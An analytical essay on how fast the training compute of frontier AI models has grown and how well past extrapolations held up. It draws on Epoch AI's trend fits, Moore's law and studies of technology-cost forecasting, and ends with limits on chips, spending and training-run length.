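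The growth estimates of 3.7× and 5.3× per year for frontier models come from the same database and the same years, but they use different definitions of the frontier. The 2022 definition included a model if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. The newer definition includes any model whose training compute was among the ten highest to date when it came out. Epoch AI prefers the ranking because outliers and small models affect it less. It also tried every group size from 5 to 20 and found growth between 5.15× and 5.44× per year, so the choice of ten makes little difference. But switching from a threshold to a ranking raises the five-year forecast sixfold.

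Part of that gap probably comes from the rising number of models. As developers release more models, the largest ones tend to stand further above the average. This affects results based on a ranking much more than results based on a threshold that moves with the average.

Epoch AI also fitted lines for individual companies. Training compute grew 5.3× per year at OpenAI (2.5× to 10.2×), 4.9× at Google DeepMind (3.8× to 6.1×) and 7.1× at Meta (4.8× to 10.1×), over periods starting between 2012 and 2017. Including only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models would raise its figure to 10.9×, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Because those five are the best-known models, people can easily overestimate the trend.

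### Testing for a change of slope

Epoch AI dated the breaks of 2018 and 2020 by comparing four kinds of curve. Let y be the logarithm of compute and T the date of a possible break.

- Simple exponential: y = a + b·t.
- Kinked exponential: y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T), so the slope changes at T but the line stays connected.
- Discontinuous exponential: separate lines before and after T, so the level can jump as well.
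- Hyperbolic growth.

Adding a break can only improve the fit, so a fair comparison has to charge for it. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of parameters the analyst fits, n the number of models, and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the score, and by convention a difference of more than ten points is very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score. Epoch AI also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the curve to nine tenths of the models, measures its error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this so that each tenth is held out once.

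For notable models as a whole, none of the more elaborate curves improved on the simple exponential enough to justify its extra parameters. The kinked curve scored 6 points worse, the discontinuous one 9 and the hyperbolic one 3, and the cross-validation errors were almost identical. The simple exponential was only narrowly better, though. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the kinked curve came out ahead in 42% of the samples, with breaks anywhere from 2013 to 2023.

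In the best kinked fit, growth accelerates at the end of 2018 to 5.6× per year, with an interval from 3.9× to more than 100,000×. The upper end is absurdly high because, if the break falls in late 2023, as few as ten models released over a few months determine the new slope. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. The hyperbolic fit's deficit of 3 points is also too small to rule out hyperbolic growth.

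The evidence for a break around 2018 is much clearer among frontier models. With the two Go programs left out, the kinked curve beat the simple exponential by 21 BIC points and the discontinuous curve beat it by 19, while the hyperbolic curve did 39 points worse. A curve with a break scored best in every resample. Estimated growth after 2018 is 4.2× per year with a kink and 4.8× with a jump. However, cross-validation error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51 with the kink, and it rose to 0.54 with the jump. Something about the frontier probably did change around 2018, but allowing for it barely helps to predict an individual model's compute. BIC also treats the AI models as independent, so the 21-point lead likely overstates the evidence.

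The Go programs are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successors to AlphaGo. Epoch AI excluded them as atypical of machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Both used so much compute for their date that they pull the line up before 2018 and flatten it afterwards. With them included, the kinked curve gives recent growth of 3.3× a year rather than 4.2×. Compounded over five years, that difference can change a forecast for the 2030s by a factor of about three.

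Epoch AI's appendix shows that, with the Go programs included, a discontinuous curve scores 6 points better than the kinked line presented in the main text as the best fit. The discontinuous curve gives recent growth of 4.4× (3.7× to 5.3×), while the kinked line gives 3.3×. The 3.3× figure is the least convincing of these estimates because the kinked line has to start its second segment at the Go programs' high level of compute. If the line can drop first, later growth is about the same as it is without those programs.

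Nobody has established what caused the slowdown. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers before 2018 ran experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Lohn (2023), whom Epoch AI cites, also found a slowdown after about 2017 using a different definition of the frontier. He used the same database, however, so his result is only partly independent.

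**The 2020 break.** Language models started well below the largest AI systems in training compute and caught up around the time of GPT-3, in mid-2020. They could grow faster than the frontier while catching up, which explains most of their 9.5× annual growth before the break. Growth then slowed to 5.0× per year. Extrapolating the earlier rate for five years would overestimate compute by a factor of about 25 if growth in fact continued at the later rate. The date of the break is uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. The later growth rate is also uncertain, because a discontinuous curve fits equally well and gives 6.7×. Epoch AI settled on 5× but says the evidence is also consistent with growth of up to 7×.

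None of the four curves levels off. Epoch AI could detect a change from one exponential rate to another, but it did not test whether compute was following an S-curve towards a ceiling.

### The largest runs in late 2026

Epoch AI's current estimate of 5× per year uses data from 2020 onward and the top five models rather than the top ten. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5× per year from January 2020 would reach that level in September 2025 and about 60,000-fold by November 2026, when Epoch AI last updated the estimate. The gap may be due to rounding, but it would also appear if the data included very few models from the past year.

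In its summary of findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, has probably passed it. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, more than 50 million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018. That implies at least 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice the figure for Grok 4.

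OpenAI has not published a figure, so Bhatia's is an estimate, but the hardware makes it plausible. OpenAI said this was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need almost nine months to perform 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast and would need three and a half months, a reasonable length for a training run.

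Astra may hold the record for training compute, but its estimate is less than a third of what 5× annual growth since Grok 4 would predict. At that rate, the record would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP 14 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. Comparing Astra with GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, gives growth of about 3× per year for OpenAI's largest models. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when both are estimates, and another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Still, the largest run with a public estimate is not evidence that records are still rising 5× per year.

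### The largest models are not always the best

A trend line fitted to the largest models can overstate how much compute went into the most capable ones. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) observed that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of under 1.6× per year, whereas growth of 5× per year would have increased compute 56-fold over the same period. Some developers trained larger models, but these didn't always perform better. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

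OpenAI had the same experience with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw it as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably used less training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-6 Astra used roughly that much a generation later.

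Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on initial training as on post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then let developers cut initial training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and the same $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

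Epoch AI therefore expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports this prediction. For about a year, though, anyone using the compute line to judge what the best available model could do would have looked at the wrong models.

### What a final training run leaves out

Developers also use compute for experiments, data generation and models they never release, none of which appears in the database. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share of R&D compute spending at three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they took total spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used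 to train the released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million.

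If final training runs use a constant share of research compute, leaving out the experiments lowers the line without changing its slope. But developers can change the share. A company that spends 10% of its research compute on final runs could, at the extreme, raise that to 100% and get a tenfold larger run from the same chips. This would sustain growth of 5× per year for another 1.4 years with no increase in total compute. The share can also fall. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 probably shrank, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI used.

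Analysts also have to decide what counts as a separate model. Two models that share a base can differ by only a small amount of fine-tuning, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out. Counting every variant would give some training runs several data points and more influence over the slope of the trend line. Epoch AI counts such a family once in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

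### Missing and imputed estimates

Analysts increasingly can't estimate the training compute of recent models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reports that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's compute chart because researchers have no estimate for them. Most of these are frontier models. None of the leading models in her timeline has a compute figure that came directly from its developer, and almost all of those from the past year lack even a crude estimate.

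Most of the plotted training compute values are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, as Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) note in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. They want developers to publish the actual numbers, which the companies already have and could release at once.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. The list cites a developer's own announcement as the source for only one compute figure, Inflection-2's. For others, Epoch AI could estimate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens or by working from the hardware. Eight entries have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included them because their performance and the hardware their developers owned suggested training on that scale. It couldn't tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

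When a developer disclosed too little for either method, Epoch AI imputed compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then used each curve to estimate compute from the new model's score, and took the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid known compute values and imputed them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest individual error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate was 4.6 times the true value.

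An average error of 2.2× is tolerable on a chart that spans ten or more orders of magnitude. But these estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts performance, because the method assumes that higher scores mean more compute. A plot of scores against the imputed values will show that relationship even if those models don't follow it. Anyone testing the relationship should first remove the models with imputed compute.

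Imputation can also make the trend too steep. Algorithms improve, so newer models need less compute to reach a given score than the older models on the reference curve did. If efficiency improves 3× per year, a model released two years after the reference models would appear to have used nine times its true compute. This overestimate grows with the release date, which raises the slope.

Epoch AI didn't impute training compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the estimate would probably have been too high. It also didn't impute compute for reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation when they answer and so may score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Most leading models now reason, so imputation no longer works for the models that matter most to the trend.

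The remaining sample is weighted towards developers who discuss their hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2, for example, is based on training time, the chips available, and statements from xAI and Musk. If developers who disclose less have been training larger or smaller models, the true growth of the top five could lie outside the 4× to 6× interval, which is based only on models that have estimates.

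## How earlier extrapolations turned out

The compute trend OpenAI published in May 2018 has proved far too steep in the more than eight years since. Growth slowed but did not stop, so anyone who took the slowdown for a lasting stall was also wrong.

### OpenAI's line after 2018

OpenAI found that AI compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2017, but it did not predict how much compute future models would use or when. It thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough reason to pay for it. New AI chips were coming, and researchers could combine methods of spreading work across many chips. Companies also used most of their neural network compute to run finished models, so they could move some of those chips to training. OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually, but it thought absolute limits were far away because the largest runs used hardware worth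 less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

On OpenAI's trend, that limit was quite close. If the hardware for one run costs $5 million and that cost grows 11.5× per year, it reaches $1 trillion in five years, or in just under six if compute per dollar doubles every two years.

Developers had already fallen behind OpenAI's trend line when OpenAI released GPT-3. Lohn and Musser (2022) compared the model with the line in *AI and Compute*, a report for a Georgetown University research centre that reused OpenAI's title. The line predicted a model trained with about 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute by the release date, but GPT-3 used about 3,640. The prediction was too high by a factor of 5.5, or about eight months of growth at the rate OpenAI had measured.

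Anyone can carry the same line from the end of May 2020 to the end of November 2026:

20,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in May 2020

78 months ÷ 3.4 months ≈ 22.9 doublings, and 2^22.9 ≈ 8 million

1.7 × 10²⁴ × 8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP

Doing that much arithmetic in a year would take more than a billion H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The extrapolated line is 28,000 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and about 14,000 times Bhatia's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how the gap widened. The record-setting models include Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023.

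| Model | Release | OpenAI's line (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 76× |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 9.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 190× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 940× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8 × 10³⁰ | about 10²⁷ | 8,000× |

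The error looks smaller when expressed as a delay. The extrapolated trend reached 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of 2023, and OpenAI reached or nearly reached that level three years and eight months later. Between GPT-3 and Astra, record training compute grew about 3.6× per year, roughly a third of the factor OpenAI had measured.

How far the extrapolation misses also depends on its starting point. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on its chart, at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Doubling that figure every 3.4 months gives nearly 7 × 10³² FLOP by now, about 50 times more than the line Lohn and Musser used gives.

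### Predictions of a slowdown

Some readers doubted from the start that the trend would last. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, reports an argument by Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than compute per project, so spending had to grow to make up the difference. The post concluded that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could not sustain this for more than about 2.5 years, or until late 2021. This was correct as an upper limit, since the largest training runs were already below the trend line when GPT-3 appeared.

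The post also made two forecasts of when a training run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, its rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in 18 years. It predicted such a run within a year if the trend held, and within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP four years after the post, so the slower forecast was correct and the extrapolation from the trend was three years early.

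In 2021 Alex Lyzhov said the trend had ended. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A model on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling had ended. His figure for recent growth was low partly because AlphaGo Zero, an outlier, set the level for 2018. He described a slowdown but did not forecast how long it would last. Extending it from GPT-3, at one doubling every three years, gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2023. Gemini Ultra used 70 times that much. This was about 160 times the compute of GPT-3, and more than Lyzhov had said the 3.4-month trend required in 2021.

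Lohn and Musser made the most detailed case that the line had to break. At the advertised peak speed of a TPU v3, one of Google's AI chips, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 to rent. That put GPT-3 at $1.65 million. They chose a low price on purpose, so as not to exaggerate the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably nearer the truth. They then followed the line upwards at constant prices:

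- $450 million for one training run by the end of 2021
- $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, by October 2022
- $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, by May 2023
- more than the entire US GDP in June 2026.

Falling compute prices would have made little difference. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of a training run would pass US GDP in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027, because the cost would still grow about 8× per year, compared with 11.5× at constant prices. Chip supply set a similar limit. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser allowed for a tenfold error in their chip count, which delayed that date by only one year.

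The trend implied that a training run would cost as much as the GDP of the United States by June 2026, but none has. Lohn and Musser correctly expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and they were also right to suspect that it already had.

An argument like Lohn and Musser's puts a latest possible date on the break in the trend but doesn't determine the growth rate afterwards. Annual growth of 5× or 2×, or no growth at all, would have avoided the absurd bill. They expected compute growth to slow rather than end abruptly, and developers to shift from ever larger models towards better algorithms and specialised applications. They suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, and expected this shift to continue. GPT-4 was released 14 months after they published, with 67 times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-6 Astra has since used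 nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4.

Their separate estimate for GPT-4 was much more accurate than the trend line. They assumed a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters and used an OpenAI formula for the least compute needed to train it well. This gave at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what GPT-4 used. The accuracy was partly luck, since the number of parameters was a guess.

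### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra after the fact

Extrapolating at a slower growth rate predicts the compute of later models more accurately. In 2024 Epoch AI tested its recommended growth of 4–5× per year against models that had already been released. Starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it calculated how much compute each growth factor would have predicted for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, then the two largest models with compute estimates. It also worked out the growth factors an analyst could have found using only models released up to June 2020, which were 3.2× for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. The table shows the same calculation for all four growth factors.

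| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4× | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9× | 7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI correctly took the close match at 4× and 5× as a sign that these rates describe recent growth accurately, but the match is weak evidence that the method can forecast. Epoch AI estimated the 4–5× range from data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Measured from GPT-3, these two models imply growth of about 4.5× and 4.3× per year, so a range fitted partly to them was very likely to match them. The two models were also released only nine months apart, so they are not fully independent tests.

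An analyst in June 2020 would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2× and 6.9×. Epoch AI points out that the actual values fall between the two resulting projections, but for Gemini Ultra those projections differ by a factor of 15. An analyst predicting the compute of the largest models would naturally have used the growth rate of the largest models, 6.9×, which would have overestimated GPT-4 by a factor of three and Gemini Ultra by a factor of five. The geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7×, would have worked very well, but the analyst had no particular reason to use it.

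Starting from GPT-3 also makes the extrapolation more accurate. An extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero, which held the compute record in 2017, overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 13 at 4× growth per year and by a factor of about 40 at 5×.

Later models provide a fairer test because Epoch AI published its range before they existed. A forecaster in May 2024 who started from Gemini Ultra and assumed growth of 4–5× per year would have predicted 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The same method would have predicted 2.3 to 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, which is two to four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This second forecast was moderately too high, but the miss is within the error of the least certain compute estimates.

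### Moore's two forecasts

The best-known extrapolation in computing began with even less data. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and packaging, but beyond a certain size too many chips were faulty. The most economical chip then had about 50 components, a number that had roughly doubled every year. Moore was a little less sure about the long term, but he expected the rate to hold fairly steady for a decade or more, which implied 65,000 components by 1975.

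Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he recalled that the points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot and that he simply extended it.

The forecast held for its ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. He also divided the growth into its sources, which OpenAI did not do for its trend line. The yearly factors below are calculated from his totals for 1959 to 1975.

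| Source of growth | Total factor | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 1.21× |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 1.24× |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | 100 | 1.33× |
| All three together | 64,000 | 2.0× |

Moore saw no reason for growth in chip area or reductions in line width to slow soon. He expected less from better design, because designers had already removed nearly all the wasted space from the densest memory chips, and he thought they could gain at most another factor of four. Without further design gains, larger chips and narrower lines would together multiply the number of components per chip by 1.5 each year, doubling it every 21 months. Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

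Twenty more years of annual doubling from 65,000 components would have given 68 billion by 1995, while the revised rate of doubling every two years gives 67 million. An Intel Pentium processor of 1995 had nearly 5 million transistors, according to the Computer History Museum. For that chip, the original line was about 14,000 times too high and the revised one about 13 times too high. The comparison overstates Moore's error a little, because his latest data point in 1975 was a memory chip, and memory chips hold more components than processors. He had also expected chips with several million components within ten years.

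Mollick (2006) finds the reputation of Moore's law curious given its actual performance, since Moore halved the rate after a decade. Loose use of the name has also helped the law survive. Moore observed that by 1995 people used it for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looked like a straight line on semi-log paper. If people can change both the quantity and the rate, they can usually find a version that held.

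### Thousands of forecasts for other technologies

One famous example can't show how often such forecasts succeed. Farmer and Lafond therefore went back through the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and forecast each one as if they didn't know what came next. This is called hindcasting. At each date they took the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and averaged them to estimate the drift μ. They extended the drift from the latest cost y:

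forecast for year t + h = yₜ + μ · h

They then compared the forecast with the actual cost h years later. Repeating this for every possible starting date and horizon gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them with horizons of 20 years or less.

Their model is the random walk with drift, in which shocks accumulate. To compare a volatile technology with a steady one, they divided each error by K, the estimated size of that technology's yearly shocks. If the forecaster uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

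E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from new shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data go back. The fraction in front accounts for error in estimating K. With five yearly changes in the data, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times K after one year, 4.5 times K after five years and 14 times K after twenty.

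The actual errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Shocks tended to persist in one direction, so a year of unusually fast progress often led into another. Farmer and Lafond added this to the model:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θ · vₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is this year's new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change. A θ of 0.63 reproduced the forecast errors at nearly every horizon up to 20 years, but that value was chosen to fit those errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, though the separate series were too short to show which value is right.

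Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more history, up to 16 years, the most they could test with a reasonable number of technologies. The growth rates must therefore have been fairly stable. The forecasts were slightly optimistic at long horizons, but the bias was too small to distinguish from chance at horizons of up to 11 years.

Extrapolation has a good record in Farmer and Lafond's results, and the error bars are as valuable as the forecasts. But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and used the full cost histories to exclude 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% per year, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to exclude it.

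### How far this record applies to AI compute

Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of one unit of a technology. The closest counterpart in the compute trend is the price of computation, which accounts for only a small part of the growth. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.41× a year, contributing 0.15 of the 0.70 orders of magnitude in a 5× annual rise. OpenAI attributed its 2018 trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

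Farmer and Lafond were less confident about extrapolating production than cost, because their exploratory work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more systematically. They extended the growth of solar energy anyway, without error bars, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. It still supplies much less than that. Training compute is more like solar production than solar panel prices, because it also measures how much people decide to buy and use.

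The speed of growth is another difficulty. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and fitted two curves to the relationship. For something that grows 5× per year, the curves imply typical yearly shocks of a factor of 2.0 or 3.5. With six years of data, the standard error of a five-year forecast would then be a factor of 9 or about 40. Neither estimate is very reliable, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the dataset, improved only 2.3× per year. But it is plausible that compute is more volatile, in which case error bars based on slower technologies would be too narrow for it.

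Fitting a trend to a longer period may not improve compute forecasts. A fit to frontier models from 2010 to mid-2020 would have made later forecasts worse, because growth had already slowed around 2018.

A handful of companies decide how large the next record training run will be, whereas the fall in solar panel prices doesn't depend on one manager's budget. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because competition left no time for a larger run. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability, although Grok 4 had used five times that much compute the year before.

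Developers may also decide to slow down together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits on their models. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text after initial training, and no laboratory would exceed one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms also improve text prediction, so a limit would restrain compute only indirectly. It could still slow the growth of compute even when money and chips were plentiful, and forecasters could not foresee that slowdown from past compute growth.

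## What chips, money, power and time allow

To judge how long training compute will keep growing 5× per year, a forecaster needs more than past totals. It helps to write the yearly growth factor as a product of the growth factors of its parts, such as the number of chips and the length of a run, and ask how long each part can keep growing. When one part stops growing, dividing the total growth factor by that part's former growth factor gives the growth that remains.

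### Splitting the growth factor

The hardware formula C = N · L · H · U multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

r = r(chips) · r(length) · r(speed) · r(utilisation)

Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to each of the first three, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest.

| Part | Growth per year | 80% interval | OOM per year |
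|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.23 |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.18 |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.15 |

The three parts multiply to 3.6× per year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute in the same data. Missing values explain the gap, since some developers disclose the number of chips and others the length of the run. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× per year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate. Utilisation may have added another 1.1× per year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models have an estimate for it.

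In orders of magnitude, longer runs supplied 0.18 of the 0.56 total, or about a third.

Compute growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× per year and that AI chips deliver 1.49× more performance per dollar each year. Multiplying these gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. This match supports the estimates, but only loosely, because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. An older price-performance estimate of 1.35× would give 4.7×, which is also close to 5×.

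These are two ways to break down the same growth, so parts of one can't be combined with parts of the other. A longer run costs more because it occupies the chips for longer, and the 3.5× already includes that extra cost.

Rising spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, or sevenfold in five years instead of 3,125-fold. Price-performance improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

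These factors also affect each other. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 because the leading developers were all trying to get more compute. A developer that triples its budget in such a market gets less compute than the chip makers' price-performance trend would suggest.

### How long a run can last

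In a separate analysis of 38 models, Epoch AI found that training runs for the five largest language models have lengthened by about 1.4× per year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× per year.

The same analysis repeats the claim that longer runs supplied about a third of growth since 2018, but that share does not follow from 1.4×. A factor of 1.4 is 0.15 orders of magnitude, about a fifth of the 0.70 in 5× growth. The one-third share comes from the earlier decomposition, which used a steeper trend in run length (1.53×), a lower total growth rate, and the top ten models instead of the top five. Removing the contribution of longer runs from 5× growth leaves 2.9× per year if that contribution is a third on the logarithmic scale, or 3.6× if it is a factor of 1.4. Over five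 years, these rates give 210-fold and 580-fold increases. The 1.4× figure is the better match for the 5× trend, since both describe the top five models since 2020.

The argument for a limit on run length is economic. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer with a fixed budget who must finish a model by a deadline T and chooses a date S to buy chips and start. Starting early leaves more time for training, but starting late buys better chips. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the run performs

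F = H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

operations per dollar, where H₀ is performance per dollar at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run is the reciprocal of the rate of improvement. With only hardware improving, at 0.281 per year, the best length is 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to start later, and their rate of improvement adds to the hardware's. Sevilla and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.541 per year for algorithms, which reduces the best length to 1.2 years.

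Epoch AI later redid the sum with algorithms improving 3× per year and hardware 1.35×:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date extends from August 2025, which has already passed, to September 2029.

This calculation ignores rising budgets because it assumes a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 suggests that the resulting run length is too long. A developer may be able to add chips partway through, but the training method is mostly fixed at the start, so a growing budget gives the developer more reason to wait for a better method. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length falls from 14.6 months to 10.2. It falls to six to seven months if the same equation uses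 Epoch AI's newer rates for algorithms and hardware, with budgets growing 2.5× to 3.5× per year. Runs on the 1.4× trend would have reached that length during 2026.

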